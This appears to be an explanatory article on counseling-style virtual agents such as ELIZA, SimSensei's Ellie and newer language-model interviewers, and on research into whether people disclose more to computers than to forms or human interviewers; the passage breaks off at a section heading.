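# Counseling-Style Virtual Agents and What People Tell Them

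## Self-disclosure and the machines that ask for it

A counseling-style agent is a computer program that holds a conversation like a counselor's interview, whether or not it treats anyone. Researchers at the University of Southern California built one of the best-known examples, SimSensei, which displays an animated woman, Ellie, who talks with people about depression and trauma. People were already typing their troubles into a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, and researchers have tried ever since to find out whether people tell machines things they hold back on forms and from other people.

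Psychologists use the term self-disclosure for telling another party personal information about oneself. A common definition adds that the speaker must do so knowingly and that the listener could not have learned the information another way. By that definition, blushing is not self-disclosure, and neither is telling a colleague something the whole office already knows. In the 1950s, the psychologist Sidney Jourard made self-disclosure measurable with a questionnaire on which people marked how much they had told their mother, father and friends about various sides of themselves. A later version, described on Carnegie Mellon University's *Jourard Self-Disclosure Questionnaire* page, has 21 items on topics such as career, emotions, tastes, personal values and sexuality. People rate how often they have discussed each with a romantic partner.

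Disclosure varies in breadth (how many topics a person covers) and depth (how intimate the information is). Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor built their 1973 social penetration theory on this distinction. As two people get to know each other, they usually widen the range of safe topics first, such as jobs and preferences, and reach painful memories only later, if at all. An interviewer who gets a stranger to describe a painful memory after ten minutes has skipped most of that sequence, which is a large part of why psychologists find machine interviewers interesting.

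### Four things "more" can mean

Reports on this research tend to say that people disclose "more" to a computer, which can mean at least four different things. A man who drinks heavily and dislikes talking about it may be more willing to talk to a program, in that he tells a researcher he would feel comfortable doing so. He may say more, measured in words or topics. He may be more truthful, admitting his real thirty drinks a week to the program but only ten to his doctor. Or he may benefit more, because he feels relieved or because someone then offers him treatment.

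People can disclose a lot without being accurate, and be accurate without being helped. A man can talk for half an hour about his job and his divorce and still understate how much he drinks. He can also give the true number to a program that does nothing with it. There is some evidence that people who disclose more don't necessarily benefit more. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Among those who used it for companionship, the ones who disclosed more reported lower well-being. This correlation may arise because unhappy people confide more, and users with fewer close ties were also readier to disclose. But it is enough to rule out treating the amount of disclosure as a measure of benefit.

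The kind of increased disclosure that matters depends on what the conversation is for. A survey collects answers to describe a population, so it needs answers that are truthful on average. A screening interview identifies individuals who may have a condition and should see someone qualified, so it needs the truth from each person. Therapy is meant to make the patient better, so even a long and honest conversation fails as therapy if the patient doesn't improve. Companionship has the least specific purpose, since a user may want only the conversation itself.

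SimSensei is meant to support screening. Its virtual interviewer, Ellie, does not provide therapy, counseling or diagnosis, as New Statesman (2014) noted in an early report. The designers wanted to give clinicians measurements of speech and behavior that often accompany distress, to use alongside the questionnaires patients already fill in. Getting people to talk a lot is useful for that purpose because the system needs speech to measure, but what they say is not necessarily franker, and talking does not necessarily help them.

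### ELIZA and the first computer interviews

The program at MIT was ELIZA, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Users typed sentences on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe, which printed the replies on the same typewriter. Weizenbaum (1966) describes the full method in *ELIZA*, and it involves no understanding. The program scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. A template attached to that keyword splits the sentence into parts, and a second rule combines some of them with a stock phrase. Given "I am very unhappy these days", a template matches "I am", and the program reuses the words that follow to produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program would treat any other words after "I am" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it types a remark with no content or, under some conditions, returns to something from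 earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep "his sense of being heard and understood". According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he had not set out to make a chatbot.

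IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts how students and colleagues told ELIZA about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. His secretary, the most famous user, had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. The episode troubled Weizenbaum and contributed to his later opposition to using machines as confidants. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his 1966 remark that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

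This is thin evidence. David Berry's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), part of the Eliza Archaeology project, compares the surviving versions of the story and of ELIZA's best-known conversation, in which a young woman talks about her boyfriend and her parents. Later writers often take the young woman to be the secretary, but nobody has established that she was. In a copy of the conversation from March 1965 she hopes to get along with her father, while in the published text it is her mother, and Berry concludes that someone tidied the exchange before it went to print. Neither the anecdote nor the edited conversation shows how many people confided in ELIZA, what they told it, or whether they would have told a person the same things. Later experiments did take up one detail of the anecdote, that the secretary wanted privacy from Weizenbaum but did not mind the machine.

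Doctors were running more systematic trials at about the same time. In 1965 Warner Slack, then a neurology resident at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues programmed a small laboratory computer to take a patient's history of allergies. The program displayed a question, such as "Have you ever had hives?", and the patient pressed a key to answer, which determined the next question. Unlike ELIZA, it did not attempt conversation. Slack (1998), in *Cyber medicine*, describes the first patient, an older man recovering from a heart attack. The man was soon laughing out loud and talking to the machine, praising and criticizing it in terms that Slack was sure he would never have used to a doctor.

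A formal study followed. *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, Slack's later review of the field, reports that patients gave the computer more relevant medical information than they had given their doctors, and that nearly all of them enjoyed the experience. Slack and Van Cura (1968), in *Patient reaction to computer-based medical interviewing*, studied the patients' response itself. When Slack's group asked patients to choose between the computer and their doctors, the answers were mixed, and some people said yes to preferring each. Slack was an enthusiast reviewing his own field. Thoroughness also explains part of his finding, because a program asks every question on its list every time and a busy doctor doesn't. "No doctor has ever been as thorough with me as your machine," one patient told the group about a later program. More thorough questioning produces more information even if patients are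 no more candid.

By 1973 the Wisconsin researchers had moved on to a much harder subject, suicide. The psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues wrote a program that interviewed people with suicidal thoughts and used their answers to predict whether they would make an attempt. They tried it on 22 patients, who preferred the computer to talking with a physician. In a separate retrospective study, the computer predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians. In a 1974 comparison, it did better than experienced clinicians with the patients who made an attempt, and slightly worse with those who did not. Time's *A computer may know*, which reported on a comparison of 72 cases, tentatively concluded that a computer could predict as well as a therapist. Because the accuracy came from a mathematical model as well as from the answers, it does not show whether the patients were franker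 with the machine. Their preference for the computer is evidence that they were willing to talk to it, but the group was very small.

### How researchers measure disclosure

The simplest measure is to ask people how willing they are to disclose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked people to rate three statements about being comfortable sharing thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots on a seven-point scale. Answers to the three statements agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of such agreement, with a maximum of 1) of 0.89 in the first round of the survey and 0.93 in the second. But people can be consistently wrong about themselves, a concern that goes back to Jourard's questionnaire. Lind (1970), in *A Study of the Self-Disclosure and Self-Presentation Variables*, addressed it by comparing how much 27 male students said they disclosed with a separate measure of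 how much they actually disclosed.

Counting words is an easy, objective way to measure self-disclosure without relying on what people claim about themselves, but it treats a minute on the weather and a minute on a bereavement as equal. The setting of a study can also mean that the count doesn't measure self-disclosure at all. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), fifty people read short stories about a young adult with career or relationship troubles, then chatted with one of two versions of a supportive chatbot from that character's point of view. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it meant that the troubles they described were not their own.

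Coding for intimacy is an attempt to fix this by having someone judge what each utterance reveals. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of people working on a task with a robot, counted words and turns, sorted everything people said into no, low or high disclosure, and noted whether each remark was prompted. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) has a finer scheme. For each utterance, an evaluator separately rates the disclosure of information, thoughts and feelings as absent, low or high. The utterance scores 0 if all three are absent, 1 if at least one is low and none is high, 2 if exactly one is high, and 3 if two or more are high.

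Somebody has to decide what counts as deep disclosure. A flat statement such as "I tried to kill myself last year" is high on information but perhaps contains no thoughts or feelings, so it would score 2. A tearful account of feeling like a fraud after a promotion could be high on both thoughts and feelings and score 3. A rule like this makes scores comparable within a study, but few people would agree that the second disclosure is deeper. Coders also can't tell from a transcript whether either statement is true.

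Medical researchers more often count the symptoms or behaviors that people admit to. Slack's review cites patients in treatment for alcoholism who found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist, and others who were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, being fired or a suicide attempt. Because people usually hide such things, researchers tend to take a higher count as a sign of more honest answers, and they are probably often right. But someone who badly wants help may exaggerate. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pointed out that early programs often gave people no way to go back and change an answer, so some "disclosures" may have been answers they would have crossed out on paper.

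Researchers can directly test whether people are telling the truth only by checking what they say against something outside the conversation, such as court files for arrests or a urine test for drug use. Such checks are rare because they cost money and need access to private records. They also work only for things that leave a trace, so they can't confirm how lonely someone was last winter. Records also have gaps, so a mismatch does not always mean that the person lied.

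Because studies use so many different scales, researchers usually express the size of a difference as an effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. For example, if people admit to an average of 6 out of 20 embarrassing behaviors on a paper checklist, with a standard deviation of 3, and people who use a computer admit to an average of 7, then d is (7 − 6) / 3, or about 0.33.

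Weisband and Kiesler combined 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that compared computer forms with paper forms or face-to-face interviews, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person in the computer group discloses more than about 63% of the comparison group, where no difference would give 50%. The two groups overlap heavily, so many people in the comparison group disclose more than the average computer user. The average also combines studies that measured different kinds of disclosure, from criminal records to consumer complaints.

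### How many people confide in chatbots now

Greist's 22 patients had to come to a clinic to confide in a computer. The programs that people confide in today run on their phones, and most use language models, AI systems that compose replies word by word after training on large amounts of text. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that in a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness drives young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

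The 68% is a poor guide to confiding, because advice can mean a recipe. The Pew Research Center asked American adults of all ages a narrower question and got lower percentages. Pew's 2026 figures, cited in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026), show that 49% use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for company. Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support or advice. A survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organization Young Life comes closest to asking about confiding itself. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and a majority of those said opening up to it was easier than opening up to certain friends or family members.

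All of these are self-reports, and the Character.AI study suggests that self-reports are underestimates. Only 11.8% of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51.0% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. The 237 participants who shared their chat histories sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of their 4,664 sessions. People who volunteer their private chats to researchers may not be typical, and 68.0% of the sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play, so some of the troubles in those conversations will have been a character's rather than the user's.

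## How a counseling-style agent conducts an interview

SimSensei works from a list of questions, as Slack's program did, but it is also designed to hold a conversation, as ELIZA was. Its virtual interviewer, Ellie, asks the questions mostly in a fixed order and responds to the answers with a small set of remarks that a good listener might make. The software understands very little of what people tell it, so its designers put much of their effort into making the conversation work without that understanding.

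### Three rounds of interviews

*SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built the system over two years, using interviews with 351 people who had answered flyers and advertisements on the classifieds site Craigslist.

In the first round, 120 paid participants talked with a human interviewer face to face. The interviewer began with small talk and neutral questions, such as where the participant was living. The interviewer then asked about possible symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and after that about traumatic events. The team looked for participant behavior that might indicate distress and for interviewing techniques a program could copy. The interviewers gave backchannels (short listening signals such as "uh huh" or a nod), showed sympathy or surprise, and asked for more when that would keep the participant talking. They also followed people into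 side topics, such as a long discussion of why a family had moved, which the team expected to be hard to automate.

The second round was a Wizard of Oz test, meaning that hidden people operated a system that participants took to be automatic. The interviewers from the first round now controlled Ellie, and could make her say only what was on a menu of 191 fixed utterances. These included 87 interview questions, 26 continuation prompts such as "Could you tell me more about that?", and 24 neutral backchannels. The rest were 14 expressions of sympathy, 11 of pleasure, 5 of surprise, and 24 other phrases such as "I don't know" and "thank you". A separate menu offered 23 nonverbal behaviors. One person could not manage speech and gesture at the same time, so each session needed two operators.

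Because the menu was a step toward automating Ellie, it had to be large enough for a skilled person to sustain a conversation with it and small enough for a program to take over. In 140 sessions, distressed participants spoke and moved in measurably different ways from the others, so Ellie could still bring out the differences the system was meant to measure, even when limited to the menu.

In the third round, the program interviewed 91 people without operators, for 15 to 25 minutes each. Ellie had a smaller repertoire of about 100 recorded utterances, 60 of them main questions. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the recordings from all three rounds.

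### From speech to a reply

Participants talk to Ellie without pressing a button, and a speech recognizer called PocketSphinx transcribes their speech as they talk. This is comfortable for participants, but the program has to work out when they have finished, and people often stop to think in the middle of a personal answer. Morbini, DeVault and colleagues (2014), in *A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk*, explain that Ellie waits for a silence of a certain length before she speaks. They set that length from the earlier recordings to make interruptions as rare as possible. Because some people pause longer than others, the program lengthens the wait whenever Ellie interrupts. In one of their examples, a participant describing the effects of poor sleep pauses for a while and resumes just as Ellie begins her next question. Ellie breaks off and says, "I'm sorry please continue."

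The recognized words go to four classifiers, each of which sorts what the person said into categories:

- The dialogue-act classifier identifies the type of utterance, such as a statement, a question, or a yes or no. It learned these types from Switchboard, a labeled collection of telephone conversations.
- The tone classifier marks the utterance as positive, negative or neutral.
- The small-talk classifier looks for answers that the designers expected, such as the name of a well-known city when Ellie asks where someone is from.
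- The topic classifier recognizes certain answers to particular questions. After "How close are you to your family?", for example, it can detect that the person claims to be close.

None of these represents what the person meant. DeVault and colleagues thought that was impossible at the time, because people answer requests such as "Tell me about the last time you felt really happy" with stories that no designer could list in advance.

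The tone classifier relies on SentiWordNet, a dictionary with about 117,000 entries. A word may have several entries, one for each of its senses and parts of speech, and each entry has a positive and a negative score. The program gives every word w a single value, its average over all those entries:

v(w) = Σ (Pos(e) − Neg(e)) / |E(w)|

Here E(w) is the set of entries for the word, |E(w)| is the number of entries, and the sum runs over each entry e. Suppose, with invented scores, that "fine" has three entries: one for "in good health" (positive 0.5, negative 0), one for "of high quality" (0.25 and 0) and one for a financial penalty (0 and 0.5). Its value is (0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 3, or about 0.08. The program does not work out which sense the speaker intended, so the penalty sense lowers the score even when a person says they feel fine.

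An utterance's tone counts as positive if the average value of its words is above one threshold, negative if it is below another, and neutral in between. The designers set both thresholds using labeled examples from their own interviews. An utterance of fewer than three words, or one containing an explicit negation such as "not", always counts as neutral.

A component called the dialogue manager then chooses what Ellie says, taking her through three phases. The rapport-building phase has easy questions, such as "What are some things you really like about LA?" The diagnostic phase asks about matters such as changes in the participant's behavior or thoughts. DeVault and colleagues call the last phase the warm-up, and Morbini and colleagues call it the positive closing, which describes it better. It is meant to send people away in a good mood, with questions such as "How would your best friend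 describe you?" Each main question has its own rules for what Ellie does next, based on the classifiers' output and how long the person spoke. Because everything she says is a recording, she cannot repeat a phrase the participant has just used, which ELIZA could do in 1966.

Another part of the system controls Ellie's body language. A camera and microphone track signals such as the participant's head position, gaze direction and smile. Morency, Stratou and colleagues (2015) explain in *SimSensei Demonstration* that the system uses these measurements both to respond to the participant and to analyze behavior linked to depression. A smile, for example, can prompt Ellie to smile back. An animator based the gestures that accompany her lines on video of a clinician talking with an actor who played a patient. The clinician treated people with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD,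 a lasting reaction to a frightening or violent experience), and almost everything she did with her face and body seemed intended to make the patient feel comfortable, safe and listened to. The software could match those gestures to Ellie's lines in advance. While listening, Ellie has to react live, and her reactions are much simpler nods and mirrored smiles.

### One conversation under the rules

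In an example from DeVault and colleagues, Ellie asks, "How have you been feeling lately?" and the participant says, "Not good at all." Averaging the words might have produced a positive score because of "good", but the word "not" makes the reply count as neutral, so Ellie offers no sympathy. The reply also took less than four seconds, which for this question triggers a continuation prompt, and Ellie says, "Can you tell me about that?"

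The participant then talks about having recently left prison, being older, having more responsibilities and not being where they ought to be in life. The answer is too long to trigger another prompt. The tone classifier marks it as negative, and Ellie says, "I'm sorry."

The long answer contains the word "not" twice, so under the exception in the published rules it should have been scored neutral. Morbini and colleagues' example does not fit the rules either, since Ellie says she is sorry to hear about someone who "can't sleep" and hasn't been eating. The most likely explanation is that the recognizer splits long answers at the pauses and the program scores each piece separately. A fragment such as "sometimes feeling sorry for myself" has no negation and could be scored negative.

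The software didn't need to know anything about prison, because "Can you tell me about that?" suits almost any short answer and "I'm sorry" almost any sad one. The participant reads understanding into these replies, as ELIZA's users did.

One can easily invent replies that the rules would mishandle. Suppose a woman answers the same question with, "My mother passed away in the spring. She was a wonderful, funny, generous woman, and we gave her a beautiful service with all her best friends." The answer is long enough to avoid a prompt, has no negation, and uses mostly positive emotional words, so the program could well reply, "That's great." Someone who says "I never sleep and I can't eat" without pausing gets no sympathy, because the negations make the reply neutral. If a man avoids the question by complaining about traffic for half a minute, his answer is long enough for Ellie to move on.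 "I'd rather be dead" takes about two seconds to say, so it would bring the same prompt as "A bit tired".

DeVault and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of failure, because mislabeling an utterance's tone could lead the system to express badly misplaced sympathy. They also had to allow for frequent speech recognition errors. The exception for short and negated replies is a crude precaution.

The automated Ellie could do less than she had under human operators. DeVault and colleagues removed her spoken expressions of surprise because they concluded that a program would often need deep understanding and background knowledge to pick the moments at which operators had chosen "wow!". Operators had also timed continuation prompts by sensing what an answer implied and where there was more to tell, whereas the automated system relied on measured time. The team dropped Ellie's looks of concern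 and surprise too, because the signals from the camera and microphone were not reliable enough to time them. They reasoned that a missing reaction is less risky than an inappropriate one, and they kept the nods and smiles because these are rarely wrong.

### How participants rated Ellie

After each interview, participants filled in a questionnaire on rapport, the feeling of being in tune with a conversation partner. The average score was 74.42 for the face-to-face interviews, 80.71 for the Wizard of Oz sessions, in which a human operator controlled Ellie, and 75.43 for the automated sessions. The operator-controlled Ellie scored significantly higher than both the automated Ellie (d = 0.44) and the human interviewer (d = 0.53). The scores for the automated Ellie and the human interviewer did not differ significantly (d = 0.07).

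People who had talked to either version of Ellie also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The figures below are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed with each of five statements.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Operators in control | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| I was willing to share information with Ellie | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| I felt comfortable sharing information | 80.5% | 75.8% |
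| I shared a lot of personal information | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| Ellie was sensitive to my body language | 40.3% | 27.5% |
| I would recommend Ellie to a friend | 69.8% | 56.1% |

Of the nine statements, only the one about whether Ellie was a good listener showed a statistically significant difference in average ratings. Ellie averaged 4.10 when run by human operators and 3.56 when automated (d = 0.61). This is roughly what one would expect given what the designers removed. The questions and the face stayed much the same, but there was no longer a person who could tell when an answer deserved a "wow" or a request for more.

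These figures support only limited conclusions. The three groups were separate samples from successive stages of the project, without random assignment. The face-to-face group was 72% male with an average age of 45.6, while the Wizard of Oz group was 54% male and averaged 39.3. The interviewers were only "semi-expert", so the automated Ellie's score cannot be used to compare her with an experienced clinician. The test statistics suggest that only about 77 of the 140 Wizard of Oz participants rated the nine statements. The ratings are also self-reported, so the 87.9% reflects how willing people said they were. DeVault and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed more objective measures.

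Surprisingly, people felt more rapport with a virtual agent operated by human interviewers than with the same interviewers in person. Differences between the samples could explain this. DeVault and colleagues suggested that people may be more comfortable revealing sensitive things to a computer, and tested this in an experiment that varied whether participants believed a person or a computer was listening.

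### The same steps with a language model

A language model can respond to what the person said, which removes the limit that shaped most of these decisions. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that is one of the closest modern counterparts to SimSensei. The user talks with one of two animated characters. Unlike SimSensei, the app attempts therapy, under a clinician's supervision. It uses acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to help people live by their values without fighting every painful thought.

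In Mind Companion's assessment stage, a language model decides what to ask and in what order, instead of following a fixed list of questions. It is instructed to explore six areas, such as how far the user accepts difficult feelings and whether they act on their values. A second, smaller model reads each reply and labels any sign of these six processes or their opposites. For example, it labels "I am a failure" as treating a thought as literal truth. Once the app has found at least one process in each area, it automatically switches to an intervention stage that concentrates on the areas where the user seems stuck.

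To write a follow-up, the main model receives the whole session transcript, the user's latest words and up to five relevant passages from therapy manuals. A participant who mentions leaving prison could get a question about the first week outside. SimSensei's first human interviewers could ask follow-ups like this, but its software could not.

Empathy in Mind Companion also starts from scores, but a language model assigns them to the whole sentence. "Nobody cares about me" might receive 0.6 for sadness, 0.3 each for anger and fear, and 0.1 for disgust, on scales from 0 to 1. Averaging dictionary scores for those four words would give Ellie's classifier little to go on. The app then blends the new score into a running value for the session:

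new session value = 0.6 × latest score + 0.4 × previous session value

If sadness stood at 0.2 before that sentence, it rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. When the session ends, the app averages the result with a long-term value, giving the session a weight of 0.4 and the past 0.6. If the long-term value was also 0.2, it rises to about 0.30, so one bad evening changes it only partly. These scores reach the main model one turn late, because the app calculates them while the model is already generating its reply, but the model can still react immediately to the words themselves.

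Mind Companion is less transparent than Ellie. When Ellie says "I'm sorry", a designer can trace the remark to a threshold and a rule. Mind Companion's emotion scores are one of seven blocks of text in the model's instructions, and no rule determines how much weight the model gives them.

Ellie has almost no memory. Her rules respond only to the latest answer, apart from some branching after particular questions. Mind Companion keeps up to 100 facts about each user from one session to the next. It would store "Sleeps 3–4 hours per night" but not that someone watched television yesterday. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes another approach, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducts research interviews and writes a profile of the participant between sessions. Memory lets an interviewer follow up on earlier topics, such as a new job. It also creates a file of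 intimate facts, and the designer has to decide who may see it.

Ellie speaks in prerecorded clips, while the newer Mind Companion can speak any sentence in a synthetic voice whose tone varies with the content. Other software animates its lips and face to match. Mind Companion judges emotion only from the transcript, so it would miss a shaking voice or a forced smile. It picks its gestures at random from a set that psychotherapists approved, whereas Ellie's nods and smiles depended on what the person was doing.

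The SimSensei team tested the automated Ellie with 91 people, but Kamber and colleagues have yet to test the complete Mind Companion app with users. Kamber's team instead had language models write replies to 320 emotional moments from 45 real therapy sessions. Eleven mental health professionals each rated ten pairs of replies without knowing which came from a therapist. GPT-5.2's replies averaged 5.30 out of 7 overall, against 3.52 for the therapists' replies. But the model's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30, and the team had excluded every moment when the therapist said fewer than 30 characters, to filter out backchannels (brief signals of listening). That rule would have excluded both of Ellie's replies to the participant who had left prison. Kamber and colleagues think their method probably accounts for the model's lead, since therapists do much of their work through brief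 remarks and body language.

### Keeping the model to the interview

Because of its limits, SimSensei asked every participant the same questions with the same voice and gestures, so differences between people's answers were unlikely to come from the interviewer. This consistency is important for a system that compares people's speech and behavior, and a language model doesn't provide it by default.

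How much an interview varies depends on its design. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), the language model had to cover ten fixed psychological topics but wrote new questions for each participant. Questions on the same topic differed quite a bit between participants. They scored 0.61 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.34 for questions on different topics.

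A model may also fail to follow its instructions. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues built a voice interviewer on an OpenAI model from June 2025 and had it interview 15 students about their use of AI. They instructed it to ask one question at a time, but 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question (28.7%) contained two or more, and participants often answered only the first. Only 21 of all 428 turns (4.9%) asked for an example or more detail, which is the main purpose of Ellie's continuation prompts. Another 116 only acknowledged the answer, and participants noticed the repetition. One recalled, "It just kept saying, wow, that's interesting." SimSensei's designers had removed "wow!" because their program could not determine when to use it, but this model had no such restriction.

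Turn-taking was also still a problem because the model did not reliably distinguish a pause from the end of an answer. It cut people off, and at other times it was silent for so long that they wondered whether it was still running. The study is small and used a deliberately simple prompt and a since-superseded model, so the percentages may not carry over to newer systems. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, is more reassuring. None of the three studies it found reported that the interviewer had made up questions or asked them in the wrong order. But in at least one of them the interviewer was administering a 123-question survey, which leaves much less room for improvisation than a conversation about someone's life. The studies also may not have checked for these errors.

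*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer that 303 people used by typing or speaking. It begins with open questions, forms a hypothesis about the person's condition, and then goes through the official criteria for that condition one at a time. To restrain the model, the researchers used a low "temperature", a setting that reduces the role of chance in choosing each word. This makes the model more consistent when it gets the same input, but interviews still differ because people give different answers. Of the participants, 57% rated the interviewer very or extremely empathic.

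A stronger measure is to bring back the fixed questions. In *AInterviewer*, Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) present a platform on which researchers write the main questions and can have the program ask them word for word, while a language model generates only the follow-ups. Separate model-based checks decide whether the person has already answered a question, refused to answer it, or had enough follow-ups on it. *Can AI interview?* (2026) divides the work the same way, explaining that researchers should be able to justify every main question on theoretical and ethical grounds.

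*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a voice chatbot that screens for depression with an interview structured very much like SimSensei's. HopeBot opens with up to 20 turns of free conversation to build rapport. It then asks the nine questions of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, in order, and ends with feedback. If an answer is ambiguous, it asks for clarification before scoring it. SimSensei could not have done this by timing answers, because a long answer can still be unclear. However, HopeBot needs almost four seconds to produce and speak each reply, while Ellie's replies were prerecorded.

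These hybrid designs keep SimSensei's script and use the language model where the old rules were weakest, which seems a sensible compromise for screening. But Gårdhus and colleagues acknowledge that generated follow-ups can still include unintended remarks or take the conversation in a direction the researcher didn't intend. This matters in an interview about trauma, where the follow-up comes just after someone has said something painful.

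## More than what: comparisons with forms and human interviewers

Ellie and her successors are useful for screening only if people tell them things that would otherwise stay hidden. Whether people do so depends on what the program replaces. In a clinic, that might be a paper questionnaire or a nurse who asks the questions aloud, and at home it might be a talk with a friend. Researchers have compared computers with all of these, and the results range from a clear gain in disclosure to a loss.

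### Paper forms

Weisband and Kiesler's average across 39 experiments, d = 0.33, combines comparisons that have little in common. The average dropped to 0.21 without six experiments whose results were far from the rest. Weisband and Kiesler also sorted the results by what the computer was compared with, what the researchers asked, and when. They counted a question as sensitive if people wouldn't normally discuss the answer with casual acquaintances or colleagues, which covered questions about mental health, drug use and criminal records.

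| Which comparisons | Effect size (d) in favor of the computer |
|---|---|
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Other questions | 0.16 |
| Studies from 1969 to 1982 | 0.63 |
| Studies from 1983 to 1986 | 0.28 |
| Studies from 1987 to 1991 | 0.44 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average computer user disclosed more than about 73% of the people who faced an interviewer, but more than only about 58% of the people who filled in a paper form. The overall average therefore depends on how many experiments used each comparison. Of the 45 comparisons, 15 involved an interviewer and 30 a paper form, and weighting the two effects by those proportions gives an average of 0.34. If the proportions were reversed, the same two effects would average 0.48.

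The effect also shrank over time, though unevenly. Studies from 1992 to 1994 showed significantly smaller effects than those from 1969 to 1982 or 1987 to 1991. Later researchers asked fewer sensitive questions, and the use of patients had also changed, but neither trend fully explained the decline. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had become used to computers, but students, who presumably knew computers best, showed an effect of 0.29, no smaller than the 0.16 for other adults. Another possibility was that programs had become more like paper forms, with blanks to fill in and buttons to click, while earlier ones made people type commands. Few of the original reports described the screen well enough to check this.

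If the decline had continued, later comparisons with paper should have found no difference, and some found none. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* pools 30 results for social desirability scales (3,746 people), 66 for the five main personality traits (2,951 people) and 96 for measures of psychopathology (16,034 people). The overall difference between computer and paper was 0.01. A social desirability scale lists flattering claims that are hardly ever true, such as never having been unkind to anyone. Someone who agrees with many of them is probably making their other answers look better too, so researchers use the score to gauge this behavior, called impression management.

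In *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) did find a difference in admissions of specific behavior. They combined 460 results from 48 samples, 125,672 people in all. The surveys covered drugs, sex, crime, abuse and suicide attempts, and people answered them on their own, either on paper or on a computer. The share of people who admitted to a behavior was on average 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% will on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behavior and 1.17 for substance use. The differences for delinquency (1.14) and for victimization (1.07), a category that included abuse and suicide attempts, were small enough to be chance.

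These findings can all be right because the questions differ. People risk little by agreeing that they worry a lot, so they have little reason to answer differently on a screen. A student who admits to using cocaine could get into serious trouble, so a greater sense of privacy could change the answer. Gnambs and Kaspar make a similar point about a 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, which found only small, mostly insignificant advantages for computers over paper but concentrated on personality and social desirability.

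The gain in admissions is small. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a rise from 10% to 11.9% is a difference of 0.019 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, or a d of about 0.06. An experiment would need around 4,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which helps explain why individual studies contradict one another.

Results from psychopathology scales don't fit this explanation well. These scales ask about symptoms that many people hide, and Weisband and Kiesler had classed psychiatric tests as sensitive, yet later studies found almost no difference between paper and computer. Depression questionnaires belong to this group, so a clinic that moves one from paper to a screen probably shouldn't expect franker answers.

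The survey results are also hard to apply to a clinic. Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, because earlier research suggested that computers make a difference only when people are anonymous. They left out patients with severe mental illness. A patient who talks to a program like SimSensei is not anonymous, since a clinician is supposed to receive the results. Weisband and Kiesler included patients and found larger effects among them than among students or other adults. They reasoned that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions feel more exposed when disclosing. But they noted that the patients probably knew less about computers, and their studies are now more than thirty years old.

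In the anonymous surveys, Gnambs and Kaspar estimated a ratio of 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when other people were taking the survey nearby. Weisband and Kiesler had found the same tendency (0.26 alone against 0.15 with others), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both results are consistent with the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who sent him out of the room before she went on typing to ELIZA.

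### Human interviewers

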